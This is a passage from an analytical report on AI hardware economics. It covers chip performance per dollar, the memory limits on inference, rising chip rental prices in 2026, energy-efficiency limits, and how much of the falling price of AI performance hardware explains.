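The estimates also use different prices. The 2022 study used list prices, which most data-centre chips don't have. For a later series on such chips, Epoch AI divided the launch price of an eight-chip Nvidia server by eight, so the result includes the cost of the server. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) bases its figure on this method. For the 2026 estimate, Epoch AI used reported deals, order values and executives' statements to work out what buyers actually paid. Launch prices don't reflect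 later discounts or any premium that buyers pay during a shortage.

### Where the gains come from

Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2016 was the P100. After inflation, a GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as a P100 did at launch, but Epoch AI puts its performance at roughly 200 times the P100's, so it provides about 37 times as much performance per dollar. That is again an improvement of 49% a year over nine years. This comparison covers only two chips, but it is some evidence that the recent rate isn't just due to the jump to Blackwell.

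Smaller transistors are the oldest source of such gains. Manufacturers fit more of them into the same area, and designers use them to add arithmetic circuits. Chips have also grown. A GB300 contains two large pieces of silicon, while the P100 had one, which helps explain the GB300's price.

Using shorter numbers also speeds up computing. As a rule of thumb, Epoch AI estimates that halving the length of the numbers doubles the speed. AI developers have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and by this rule, going from 32 to 4 would make computing eight times faster. But they can't keep doing this, because a 4-bit number can take only 16 values, and most of the easy gains were gone by 2025. The 49% figure discounts shorter numbers, so it depends less on these gains than a plain count of operations would.

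Specialised circuits have contributed as much as either. Nvidia rates the H100 at 67 trillion operations a second in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. On its tensor cores the same chip does 495 trillion in a 19-bit format, and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit numbers. The tensor cores and the shorter numbers together make it 30 times faster at the work AI needs, on the same piece of silicon. (Efficient chips also use less energy for each operation, which lowers the running cost.)

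Engineers also get more out of each chip by linking more chips closely together. Nvidia sells its Blackwell Ultra chips in groups of eight and in groups of 72, called GB300 NVL72. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), each chip in the larger group has about 1.9 times the inference capacity of one in the smaller group in Epoch AI's model. Peak FLOP/s per chip barely differs between the two groups, because the silicon is the same.

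### Why peak speed misleads for inference

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. *AI Hardware Memory Systems SRAM vs DRAM Inference Architecture* illustrates this with a model of 70 billion parameters. If each parameter is stored in 8 bits, the chip must read about 70 gigabytes per token. An H100's memory delivers 3.35 terabytes a second, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, so each token takes 21 milliseconds. The arithmetic, about 140 billion operations, would take 0.07 milliseconds at peak speed, so the processor is idle more than 99% of the time.

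When a chip generates text for a single user, doubling its FLOP/s would hardly help, but faster memory helps a great deal. The H200 has the same processor and peak FLOP/s as the H100, but its memory delivers 4.8 terabytes a second, so it would generate text for that user 43% faster.

Engineers describe this trade-off with a formula known as the roofline:

attainable speed = the smaller of (peak FLOP/s) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte read)

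*How to keep pushing ML accelerator performance?* (Verhelst, Benini and Verma, 2025) uses rooflines to survey how computing and memory technologies together limit AI chips. An H100 needs to do about 590 operations for each byte it reads to keep its 8-bit circuits busy, but generating text for one user takes only two operations per byte.

The usual remedy is to serve many users at once, so that the chip reads the parameters once and uses them for the next token of every conversation. In principle, it could serve about 300 users before arithmetic became the limit, but in practice memory often runs out first. For each conversation, the chip stores intermediate results for all the text so far, called the key-value cache, and must read all of it for every new token. AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, build up very large caches. Training has less of this problem because the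 computer processes many tokens of a text together and does far more arithmetic for each byte it reads.

Memory has also improved more slowly than arithmetic. Across 47 AI chips from 2010 to 2023, Epoch AI found that speed at a given precision doubled every 2.3 years, while memory capacity and bandwidth doubled only every four years. Some designers speed up memory access by putting the memory on the processor itself. A chip from Groq moves data at 150 terabytes a second, according to *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, compared with 8 for Nvidia's B200. But on-chip memory holds little, so a large model has to be spread over many chips.

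Serving more users at once raises a machine's total output but makes each user wait longer. Nexithon Technologies cites tests of Vera Rubin, the Nvidia generation after Blackwell, that the industry group MLCommons published in November 2026. With 1,536 requests at once, the system produced 48,929 tokens a second, but each user got only 32 a second, and one request in ten waited more than nine seconds for its first token. With five requests at once, each user got 161 tokens a second with almost no wait, but the system produced only 804 a second in total. The hardware cost of a token can therefore differ by a factor of about 60, depending on how long users are willing to wait.

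### An index for inference

Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, built an Inference Performance Index for Epoch AI that estimates how much work each system could do on a fixed set of tasks. The index includes memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. According to Nexithon Technologies, a GB300 scores roughly 25 times as high as an H100 on agentic work, ten times its advantage in 8-bit FLOP/s.

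Memory capacity and the larger group of chips probably explain much of this. Memory bandwidth can't explain it alone, since a GB300 has only about 2.4 times as much as an H100. Suppose a model's parameters take up 500 gigabytes. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes in total, which leaves 140 gigabytes for users' conversations, or 17.5 per chip. A group of 72 GB300s has about 280 gigabytes per chip and needs to store the parameters only once, which leaves about 273 gigabytes per chip. Each GB300 therefore has about 16 times as much room for conversations as each H100. The advantage would be much smaller for a model that fits easily on one H100.

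Tests on real machines also show very large gains. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports results from the testing firm Artificial Analysis in which each GB300 in a group of 72 sustained 57.5 agents at once and each H200 sustained 1.4, a 41-fold difference. The difference in cost is smaller. NVIDIA advertises a cost per million tokens "up to" ten times lower than on the H200, and most customers probably save less than this because it is the seller's best case.

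Li then applied the index to Epoch AI's chip sales data in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, and found that the world's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Neither figure measures a fall in price, because both include the growing number of chips. But dividing the first by the second shows that each unit of peak 8-bit capacity could do about 1.8 times as much agentic work as a year before.

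This makes the cost of computing hard to sum up in one rate. Going from an H100 to a GB300 gives a buyer about 1.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic per dollar of chip, or 2.3 times as much peak performance if operations are multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. On Li's index, it gives about 15 times as much agentic inference. I trust the last figure least because it comes from a model of particular workloads and leaves out the extra cost of linking 72 chips, but even half that gain would be far larger than the gains in FLOP/s.

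Better use of memory can produce similar gains on chips that companies already own. Nexithon Technologies describes how the storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius ran 512 coding-agent sessions on a server with eight Blackwell chips. When the chips used only their own memory, 60% of the work of reading in text repeated calculations from earlier in the session. Keeping the results of those calculations in shared flash storage raised output per chip-hour 3.7-fold. WEKA sells such storage, so this too may be a favourable case.

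### Why rents rose in 2026

Epoch AI's series on performance per dollar ends in 2025. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) uses data from the price tracker Silicon Data and the payments company Ramp to show that the price of renting AI chips rose in 2026 while the price customers paid for tokens fell. For the B200, a Blackwell chip, the price for immediate rental rose 28% between May and November, according to Silicon Data figures in a December news item from TMTPost, *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. Prices for 12-month contracts rose 22% and those for 24-month contracts 14%, which would make sense if buyers expected the shortage to ease. Rents for older chips such as the H100 and A100 rose less.

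Older chips were still expensive for their age. The H100, a 2022 design, rented for $2.74 an hour in October, according to EconoTimes' figure for completed rentals. At that rate, an H100 in constant use brings in $24,000 a year before running costs, nearly as much as a new one cost in 2025. All these figures are approximate, because contracts differ and many deals are private. Yicai Global's *Shanghai Metals Market Launches Computing Power Rental Price Index* (2026) describes the same difficulty in China, where hardware specifications vary and actual transaction prices are unclear.

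A 28% higher rent for a B200 makes each operation 28% more expensive for the renter, which cancels about seven months of improvement at 49% a year. The chip is as efficient as before, but its rent depends on what other customers would pay for it, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Production costs have also risen. High-bandwidth memory is the most expensive part of an AI chip, and Epoch AI notes that demand for AI chips had already driven up memory prices in 2025, even for phones and cars.

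Greater efficiency can push up the rent on chips. If new software lets a B200 serve twice as many customers, a company that sells tokens can afford to pay more per hour to rent it. The cost of a token may still fall. With rents up 28% and output per chip up 50%, the hardware cost per token drops by 15%. A developer training a model also pays the higher rent but gains nothing from better inference software.

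The H100's rent is also a check on the 25-fold figure. If buyers could rent as many GB300s as they liked for $6 an hour, nobody running agents would pay more than 24 cents an hour for an H100. H100s rent for more than ten times that, probably both because buyers can't get enough new chips and because they use the old ones for work where the new chip's lead is closer to the 2.5-fold difference in arithmetic.

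Companies that bought their chips before 2026 don't pay the higher rents, and their purchase cost per operation is fixed. But they could rent those chips to someone else, so each hour they use them for their own models now costs them more in lost income.

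## How much does energy efficiency matter?

Electricity made up only about 5% of the cost of renting an H100 in late 2026, so a more efficient chip saves its user little on power. Efficiency matters more where electricity is scarce, because it determines how much computing a data centre can do with a fixed power supply. If efficiency keeps improving at the current rate, chips may reach the nearest physical limit in only about a dozen years.

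### From Koomey's law to AI chips

Manufacturers rate chips in FLOP/s per watt, which equals FLOP per joule because a watt is one joule per second. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the efficiency of leading AI chips had doubled about every two years. At 40% a year, efficiency improves about 29-fold in a decade. In 16-bit arithmetic, the H100 reached 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule and Meta's MTIA chip reached 2.1 × 10^12.

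More recent data point to a similar rate. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the record for power capacity at a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Epoch AI also found that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months. Power therefore grew 2.3-fold a year and computing 3.3-fold, so computing per watt rose by about 43% a year. This is indirect evidence, since the same site did not always hold both records.

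Energy efficiency improved faster before 2000 than it has since. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites Koomey's law, the finding that operations per joule doubled every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000. Since then, the doubling time has been about 2.7 years. ENIAC used 300 joules per operation. An H100 does about 4 × 10^14 times as many operations per joule, though on much shorter numbers. This gain equals 49 doublings in 76 years, or one every 1.6 years.

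Much of the early progress came from Dennard scaling, named after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard. Each time a transistor switches, the chip charges a capacitance C to a voltage V, which takes energy proportional to CV². If engineers halve a transistor's dimensions and its voltage, C halves and V² falls to a quarter, so each switch takes an eighth of the energy. Four times as many transistors then fit in the same area and can switch twice as fast, yet the chip produces no more heat (4 × 2 × 1/8 = 1).

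Dennard scaling ended in the mid-2000s because voltages could not keep falling. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off. Each 60-millivolt reduction in the voltage at which it turns on increases the leakage about tenfold, even in an ideal transistor. As features shrank from 1 micrometre to 100 nanometres, leakage rose from about 0.01% of switching power to about 10%, according to figures that Ho and colleagues cite. Later transistor designs leak far less, but supply voltages are still around 0.7 volts. At a fixed voltage, halving the dimensions only halves the energy per switch, so a chip with four times as many transistors running at the same speed produces twice the heat.

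Since then, chip designers have relied more on numbers with fewer bits and on specialised circuits. The number of transistors in a simple multiplier grows with the square of the number of bits, so in theory a 16-bit multiplication takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. GPUs and TPUs also share control circuits among many arithmetic units, which saves energy but limits what the chips can do well.

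### What the electricity costs

Ho and colleagues estimated that running an H100 at its full 700 watts for five years, at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, would cost about $3,000, or 10% of the chip's $30,000 price. This estimate covers only the chip's own electricity. To include the rest of the server, the network, cooling and power losses, Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 2.5, which gives 1.75 kilowatts for an H100 at peak.

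*Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) reports that US industrial customers pay about 7 to 8 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity. At that price, an H100 at full power and everything around it use 12 to 14 cents' worth of electricity an hour. Halving their power use would save under 7 cents an hour, or about 2% of the $2.74 an hour that renters were paying for an H100 in October 2026.

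Electricity is also a small part of the cost of a whole training run. The 10^26 FLOP run that Brown and Fogelson priced takes about 70 million H100-hours and uses roughly 120 gigawatt-hours of electricity. The electricity costs about $9 million, out of a total of $192 million at October's rents. A single chatbot message uses very little electricity, though agents use much more. Ostrovsky (2026) estimates in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that a 100-word prompt to a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. At industrial prices, a dollar buys enough electricity for more than 20,000 such messages.

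Electricity used to be a larger share of the cost of computing. It made up about a third of ENIAC's lifetime cost in Brown and Fogelson's calculation and about a quarter of TITAN's. Its share is lower now partly because Nvidia's margin is high. If that margin is 70%, an H100 that sold for $26,000 in late 2025 cost about $7,800 to make. Five years of electricity for it, including its share of cooling and other overhead, costs about $5,700. If competition cut Nvidia's margin sharply, electricity would become one of the main costs of computing, and efficient chips would save their owners a much larger share of the total.

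### Power as a limit on quantity

A company that can afford electricity may still have to wait for it. A large data centre needs a grid connection, transformers and generating capacity, and each can take years to arrange. Columbia Business School describes local moratoriums and long queues for US grid connections, which lead developers to choose sites based on available power. Public opposition adds to the difficulty. In a survey cited in *The hard physics and complex economics of AI's insatiable hunger for power* (Gillin, 2026), three-quarters of Americans opposed new data centres in their communities.

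Delaying a data centre's opening costs far more than its electricity. A one-gigawatt facility could power about 570,000 H100s, which at October's rents would bring in about $14 billion a year if customers rented all of them, while the facility's electricity would cost about $660 million. Its owner could pay several times the normal price for power and still make more money by opening a year sooner. This helps explain why AI companies have turned to gas turbines on their own sites. Ostrovsky gives the example of xAI, which brought a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days, though nitrogen dioxide levels in nearby Memphis neighbourhoods rose sharply after the turbines were installed.

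When the power supply is fixed, efficient chips are the main way to get more computing from it. In November, the largest AI data center by power capacity was the 1,037-megawatt site that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). But the largest by computing capacity was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The table combines Epoch AI's power and computing figures. The power figures exclude cooling.

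| Site | Computing (H100 equivalents) | Power for computing equipment | Watts per H100 equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, planned for 2028 | 1.7 million | 1,925 MW | 1,130 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene, November 2026 | 1.0 million | 824 MW | 820 |
| Colossus 2, November 2026 | 1.5 million | 946 MW | 630 |
| Meta Hyperion, planned for 2028 | 3.7 million | 1,632 MW | 440 |

On these figures, Hyperion will do more than twice as much computing as New Carlisle while using less power. The exact ratios are uncertain, because one in five of Epoch AI's power estimates is off by a factor of more than 1.4.

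Training runs need more power every year. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, drew about 19 megawatts, and training Grok 3, released two years later, drew about 110. Since 2020, training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year, while the power needed to train them has roughly doubled each year. More efficient chips contributed a factor of 1.4 a year, and longer training runs and better use of the chips probably account for most of the remaining factor of 1.8. Counted in doublings, energy efficiency therefore supplied about a fifth of the growth in training compute, and extra power supplied about two-fifths.

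If the trend continues, training a leading model could take 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade, according to Ostrovsky, while the largest US power plant generates about 7. Without four more years of efficiency gains at 40% a year, the same computation would take about 38 gigawatts. Developers would probably train a smaller model instead. They could also spread a run over several sites. Epoch AI has described how a 10-gigawatt run might work across a dozen.

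Growth in the size of single sites may already be slowing. If the power capacity of the largest site kept doubling every ten months, it would reach about 3.6 gigawatts by the second quarter of 2028. The largest site that Epoch AI tracks for that date, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, is due to reach 2.3 gigawatts. But Epoch AI lists only sites where construction has begun, and a gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so this comparison may miss some sites that start later and still finish by then.

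### Are chips or power scarcer?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has written that "efficiency determines how fast intelligence can scale", according to Axios. Huang has a commercial interest in this claim, but it is right if power is what limits AI's growth. If chips are the limit, a more efficient chip helps mainly when it also does more computing for its price.

China provides some evidence that chips have limited AI more than energy has. Rui Ma, an analyst of Chinese technology, toured the country's AI centres in 2025 and found that people there "treated energy availability as a given", according to Fortune (2025). Yet China, which had limited access to the best chips, had only 15% of the computing power in Epoch AI's 2025 survey of AI supercomputers, while the United States had 75%.

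The H100's high rental price in late 2026 also suggests that chips are scarcer than power. If power were the scarcest input and new chips were easy to buy, operators would replace their H100s with chips that do about twice as much work with the same power. Power may still be scarcer than chips at particular sites.

Litowitz and colleagues also conclude that hardware was the binding constraint in 2024, but their argument is weak. They estimate that the electricity AI used in the United States that year could have generated 44,500 tokens a day for every person in the world, compared with about 125 actually generated. But AI data centres used all of that electricity, so none of it was spare. They also estimate that training used only 30–40% of it, which can't explain a 350-fold gap. More likely, the token count or the assumed energy per token is badly wrong.

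Anthropic expected in 2025 that the US AI sector would need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028, and warned that the energy system was not equipped for such rapid growth. Ostrovsky thinks US supply will probably keep up, because companies that can pay for chips can also pay for power. The existing grid could also spare 76 gigawatts if data centres cut their annual consumption by 0.25%, by partly shutting down when demand peaks. That cut equals turning everything off for about 22 hours a year, but Ostrovsky notes that data centres would already do this if it were easy.

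### The Landauer limit

Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing information. Suppose a memory cell holds a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a computer resets it to 0. Before the reset the cell could be in either of two states, which gives it an entropy of k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Afterwards it can be in only one state, with an entropy of zero. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. Releasing heat Q into surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T, so:

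Q ≥ kT ln 2

At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, the theoretical minimum energy needed to erase one bit is 1.38 × 10^−23 × 300 × 0.693, or 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. Rolf Landauer published this limit in 1961.

An H100 uses about 7 × 10^−13 joules for each 16-bit operation, which is 250 million times the minimum energy needed to erase a single bit. If each operation had to erase only one bit, chips whose efficiency improved by 40% a year would reach the limit 57 years after the H100's release in 2022. But today's circuits erase many bits in each operation. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs. Ho and colleagues estimate that an efficient chip switches 30 to 3,000 transistors for each 4-bit operation. If a 16-bit operation switches 16 times as many transistors, and each switch erases one bit, chips would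 reach the limit 25 to 39 years after 2022.

*Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) predicted that energy efficiency would reach the Landauer limit within 15 to 60 years, but it assumed that efficiency would keep doubling every 1.57 years, which is faster than it has doubled recently.

### The limit for present chip technology

Ordinary chips will probably stop improving well before they reach the Landauer limit. Nearly all of them use CMOS (complementary metal-oxide semiconductor) technology, in which switching a transistor or charging a wire turns almost all the stored energy into heat. Storing a bit reliably also takes perhaps 10 to 100 times the Landauer minimum, since random thermal motion would otherwise flip it too often. Ho and colleagues add up the energy of the transistors and the wires:

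energy per operation = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × wires × voltage²)

They then give each quantity a range for a CMOS chip designed for the greatest possible efficiency at 4-bit arithmetic:

| Quantity | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10^−20 to 10^−18 joules | Earlier estimates for irreversible switches |
| Switches per operation, and wires charged | 30 to 3,000 | From a bare multiplier to one with control circuits |
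| Wire capacitance per metre | 2 × 10^−11 to 2 × 10^−10 farads | From a tenth of today's value to today's value |
| Average wire length | 12.5 to 190 nanometres | Five times the width or spacing of future transistors |
| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | From a low practical minimum to an industry forecast |

In the middle of these ranges, transistors and wires each take about 5 × 10^−17 joules per operation. Ho and colleagues drew many random combinations of values and got a typical limit of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. After adjusting for the length of the numbers, this is about 207 times the H100's efficiency. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, chips would reach that limit in 2038, 16 years after the H100's release. The estimate is rough, and one standard deviation either way covers gains from about 40-fold to 1,000-fold, or dates from 2033 to 2043.

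The growth in training compute would use up these gains much sooner. Training compute has recently grown fivefold a year, and at that rate it grows 207-fold in a little over three years. Even if engineers reached the CMOS limit tomorrow, developers with a fixed power supply could sustain that growth for only about three years.

The estimate may also be too optimistic for real work, because it mainly counts the wires inside the arithmetic units. Ho and colleagues report that reading one bit from separate memory takes about 5 × 10^−12 joules, while a 16-bit operation takes about 1.5 × 10^−13. In the earlier example of a model with 70 billion 8-bit parameters generating text for one user, reading the parameters takes about 2.8 joules per token and the arithmetic takes about 0.02, so better arithmetic circuits would save almost no energy.

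### Ways past the limit

Shorter numbers already make the chips that AI companies use every day more efficient. At the same power rating, halving the length of the numbers has made Nvidia's chips two to three times as fast, less than the fourfold improvement that theory suggests. Shorter numbers bring chips closer to the CMOS limit but not past it, because Ho and colleagues' estimate of the limit already assumes 4-bit numbers. Moving from 16-bit arithmetic on an H100 to 4-bit arithmetic at the limit would give a developer about 3,400 times as many operations per joule, but each operation would be much less precise.

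Some of the assumptions behind the limit might not apply to analogue and in-memory computing. An analogue chip represents numbers as continuous quantities such as currents. An in-memory chip calculates where the data is stored, which would save much of the energy spent moving parameters. Neither has yet had much effect on large-scale AI. Nvidia, Google and Amazon, whose chips accounted for about 85% of spending at the end of 2025, all build digital processors that read most of their data from separate memory. Even Groq's chips, which keep their memory on the processor, are digital.

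*Energy-Efficient Algorithms* explains that reversible computing is the only way around the Landauer limit. A reversible circuit keeps enough information to reconstruct its inputs from its outputs, so it doesn't have to erase bits at each step, and it recovers most of the energy from each switch instead of releasing it as heat. Ho and colleagues leave reversible computing out of their estimate because it would require a substantial redesign of chips and is very hard to build with CMOS. Much more efficient hardware of some kind may be possible, since the human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody has trained or run a leading AI model on a reversible chip.

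## How fast is AI getting cheaper, and how much of that is hardware?

Since 2023, the price of using an AI model to get a given score on a difficult test has fallen about 13-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. Chips have improved by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5 a year, so hardware explains roughly 10–16% of the fall on a logarithmic scale. Two other studies from 2026 give main estimates of the decline that range from about tenfold a year to almost nothing, largely because they define the price differently.

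### Price at fixed performance

AI companies charge by the token, with one price for the text a customer sends and usually a higher one for the text the model writes. The cost of having a model answer a test question is:

cost per question = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

Researchers measure the price at fixed performance by choosing a test and a score, then finding the cheapest model on sale at each date that reaches that score. The cheapest model is often a new one, so this method tracks the price of an ability across different models.

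In November 2021, OpenAI's GPT-3 cost $60 per million tokens and scored 44% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. By October 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B scored 75% and cost $0.07, according to data from Epoch AI. The price per token of at least matching GPT-3's score had fallen about 860-fold, or roughly tenfold a year. Part of this drop came in 2022, when OpenAI cut the price of GPT-3 itself to $20.

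Epoch AI used prices like these to estimate in 2025 that the price of reaching a given score on a test fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. That early estimate compared prices per token. Reasoning models generate many tokens before they answer, so they can be expensive per question even when they are cheap per token.

### A 13-fold fall each year

In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) instead used the cost of completing the test. For five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill, Roodman found the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and token limit that reached each score. The price fell by an average of 47% a quarter. At that rate, it falls about 13-fold in a year (0.53^4 ≈ 0.08).

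How fast prices fall varies a lot between tests. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of the study, reports a fall of 7- to 10-fold a year for puzzles based on games and 16- to 19-fold for maths problems. The price of achieving a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. One possible reason is that a company can charge a premium for a new level of performance until its competitors catch up.

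The fall in cost is also uneven. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast it could reshape* (2026) reports that costs on FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems, changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026. Roodman's detailed data start in 2023, and the evidence for a similar rate before then is coarser. Roodman and Bye consider their numbers "reasonably representative of reality" but not exact.

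Their main example comes from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, a score of 75% cost about $0.30 a question with an OpenAI model they call o3. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, about 725 times less. They probably mean the smaller o3-mini, because they date the earlier model to 31 January 2025, the day OpenAI released it. If they mean the full o3, which came out in April, the price fell that far in only about 15 months.

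Either way, the example shows a much faster fall than the study's averages. A price that falls 13-fold a year falls 47-fold in 18 months. Even a price that starts falling at 75-fold a year and slows steadily towards 4.7-fold a year falls only about 140-fold in that time.

### Hardware, algorithms and competition

AI prices can fall because chips get cheaper, because models need less computing for the same result, or because sellers accept smaller profits. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate these causes. They found that the price of a given level of AI performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year between April 2024 and November 2025.

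They took the number of tokens each model used on a test and multiplied it by the lowest price any provider charged at the time. They kept only models on the price-performance frontier, leaving out any that an earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. Then they fitted this equation:

ln(cost) = a + b × ln(s / (1 − s)) + c × t

Here s is the model's score as a fraction and t is the time in years. The term with s accounts for the higher price of better scores, so c measures how the price changes each year among models with the same score. On GPQA Diamond, c was about −1.67. Since e^1.67 is 5.3, the price fell by a factor of 5.3 a year. On AIME, a set of competition maths problems, it fell by a factor of 11.7 a year.

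Gundlach and colleagues repeated the calculation for open-weight models alone. Anyone can download and run these models, and several companies often sell access to the same one, so none can charge much more than it costs to run. If that holds, the price of open models falls only when the technology improves. It fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold on AIME. Prices fell faster across all models, which the researchers attribute to competition reducing the profit margins on closed models.

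Finally, they divided the open-model figure by the yearly improvement in hardware and counted what was left as algorithmic progress. They took the hardware rate from Rahman, who found that performance per dollar rises about 30% a year. However, they treated this as a 30% fall in cost, which would be an improvement of 1.43 times instead of 1.3. Using 1.3 raises the algorithmic factor from about 3.2 to about 3.5:

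| Yearly factor | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in price, all models | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Fall in price, open models only | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Competition (all ÷ open) | 1.15 | 2.5 |
| Hardware | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Algorithms (open ÷ hardware) | 3.5 | 3.6 |

The two algorithmic factors match closely, which is reassuring, but the 90% interval for each runs from about 1.5 to 7 or 8. For SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real software, there were too few open models to separate the causes. The interval for its overall price change runs from a 32-fold fall per year to an increase.

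The estimate for competition is the least reliable of the three because it is small on one test and large on the other. It may also include some technical progress. If a closed developer finds a cheaper way to run its models and keeps it secret, it can cut prices faster than the sellers of open models, and this method would count the cut as competition.

It is unclear how strongly open models now compete with closed ones. Gundlach and colleagues report that in November 2025, open models dominated the low- and mid-cost part of the GPQA Diamond frontier, while closed models had the best scores. Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that the threat from open models is smaller than it looks, because closed developers' models are also getting cheaper at every level of performance. GPT-5.6 Luna, a closed model that costs a small fraction of a cent per question,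 supports this.

### What counts as an algorithm

The algorithmic factor covers whatever is left after the other two. In an earlier analysis from 2025, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues listed some of the methods behind it. Developers can train a small model on the outputs of a large one (distillation) or build "mixture of experts" models, which use only part of the network for each token. They can also store parameters in fewer bits or schedule users' requests more efficiently.

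Some of these methods depend on hardware. Storing numbers in 4 bits, for example, saves the most on chips with 4-bit circuits. Developers can also train a small model for much longer than usual so that it performs like a larger one. Each answer then costs less, but only because the developer used more compute in training, which cheaper chips made affordable. Dividing out the price of the chips that run the model doesn't remove this contribution from hardware, so it is counted in the algorithmic factor.

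The 2025 analysis provides a rough check on that factor. It compared older and newer open models at the prices providers charged in mid-2025, when all of them could run on the same hardware, so better chips should explain little of the difference in price. Newer models were still 3 to 12 times cheaper at the same score for each year between releases, depending on the method. A factor of 3.5 is near the low end of that range.

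The researchers acknowledged that open-model prices reflect speed as well as cost, because some providers charge more for running a model faster. Using the cheapest provider's price for each model reduces this problem but may not remove it.

### Hardware's share of the fall

Counted in doublings, as with training compute, hardware's share is a ratio of logarithms:

hardware's share = ln(hardware factor) ÷ ln(total fall)

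If hardware improves 1.3-fold a year and AI prices fall 13-fold, hardware accounts for 10% of the price decline, measured in natural logarithms (0.26 ÷ 2.56). If hardware improves 1.5-fold a year, close to Epoch AI's recent estimate for chips, its share is 16%. If chips had stopped improving and nothing else had changed, prices would still have fallen 9- to 10-fold a year.

Roodman and Bye's comparison with other technologies gives nearly the same result. They say that AI is getting cheaper six times faster than compute did, measured on a logarithmic scale. Compute's long-run rate of improvement would therefore explain about a sixth of the fall in AI's cost on that scale, though their data for compute end in 2001.

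The share is larger where prices fall more slowly:

| Price at fixed performance | Yearly fall | Hardware's share at 1.3-fold | Hardware's share at 1.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly reached score (Roodman and Bye) | 75-fold | 6% | 9% |
| Average (Roodman) | 13-fold | 10% | 16% |
| GPQA Diamond (Gundlach and colleagues) | 5.3-fold | 16% | 24% |
| Score first reached two years ago (Roodman and Bye) | 4.7-fold | 17% | 26% |
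| Lowest range of GPQA Diamond scores (Gundlach and colleagues) | 1.7-fold | 49% | 76% |

Hardware thus explains little of the fall in price when a capability is new, because competition and better methods cut the price much faster than chips do. As those gains slow and chips keep improving at the same rate, hardware explains a larger share. For the weakest models, it may explain most of the fall. This assumes that sellers pass the savings on to customers and that better chips reduce the cost of every model equally.

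Peak arithmetic may also understate hardware's contribution. Li estimates that each unit of 8-bit computing capacity could do about 1.8 times as much agentic work as a year earlier. If inference per dollar of hardware rose by 1.5 × 1.8, or 2.7-fold a year, hardware would explain nearly 40% of a 13-fold fall. That share is probably too high for tests like GPQA Diamond, because much of the gain comes from extra memory for the long histories that agents build up, and the questions on these tests are short.

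The higher rents of 2026 have the opposite effect. Renting a B200 cost 28% more in November than in May. If the price of a fixed level of AI performance falls 13-fold a year, it falls 3.6-fold in six months. For a company that kept renting the same chip, algorithms and competition would have had to cut the price 4.6-fold to produce that fall despite the higher rent. Even a company whose hardware improved at 49% a year would have paid about 5% more for each operation. Hardware's share was around zero, or slightly negative, for companies that rented by the hour.

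### The best models cost more to run

The best models have become more expensive to run, even as the price of a fixed level of performance has fallen. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running the record-holding model on each test rose 3- to 18-fold a year, though these rates are rough because each test had only five to seven record-holders. Record scores came from larger models that wrote longer chains of reasoning. If the price of inference falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much inference, the record score becomes ten times as expensive.

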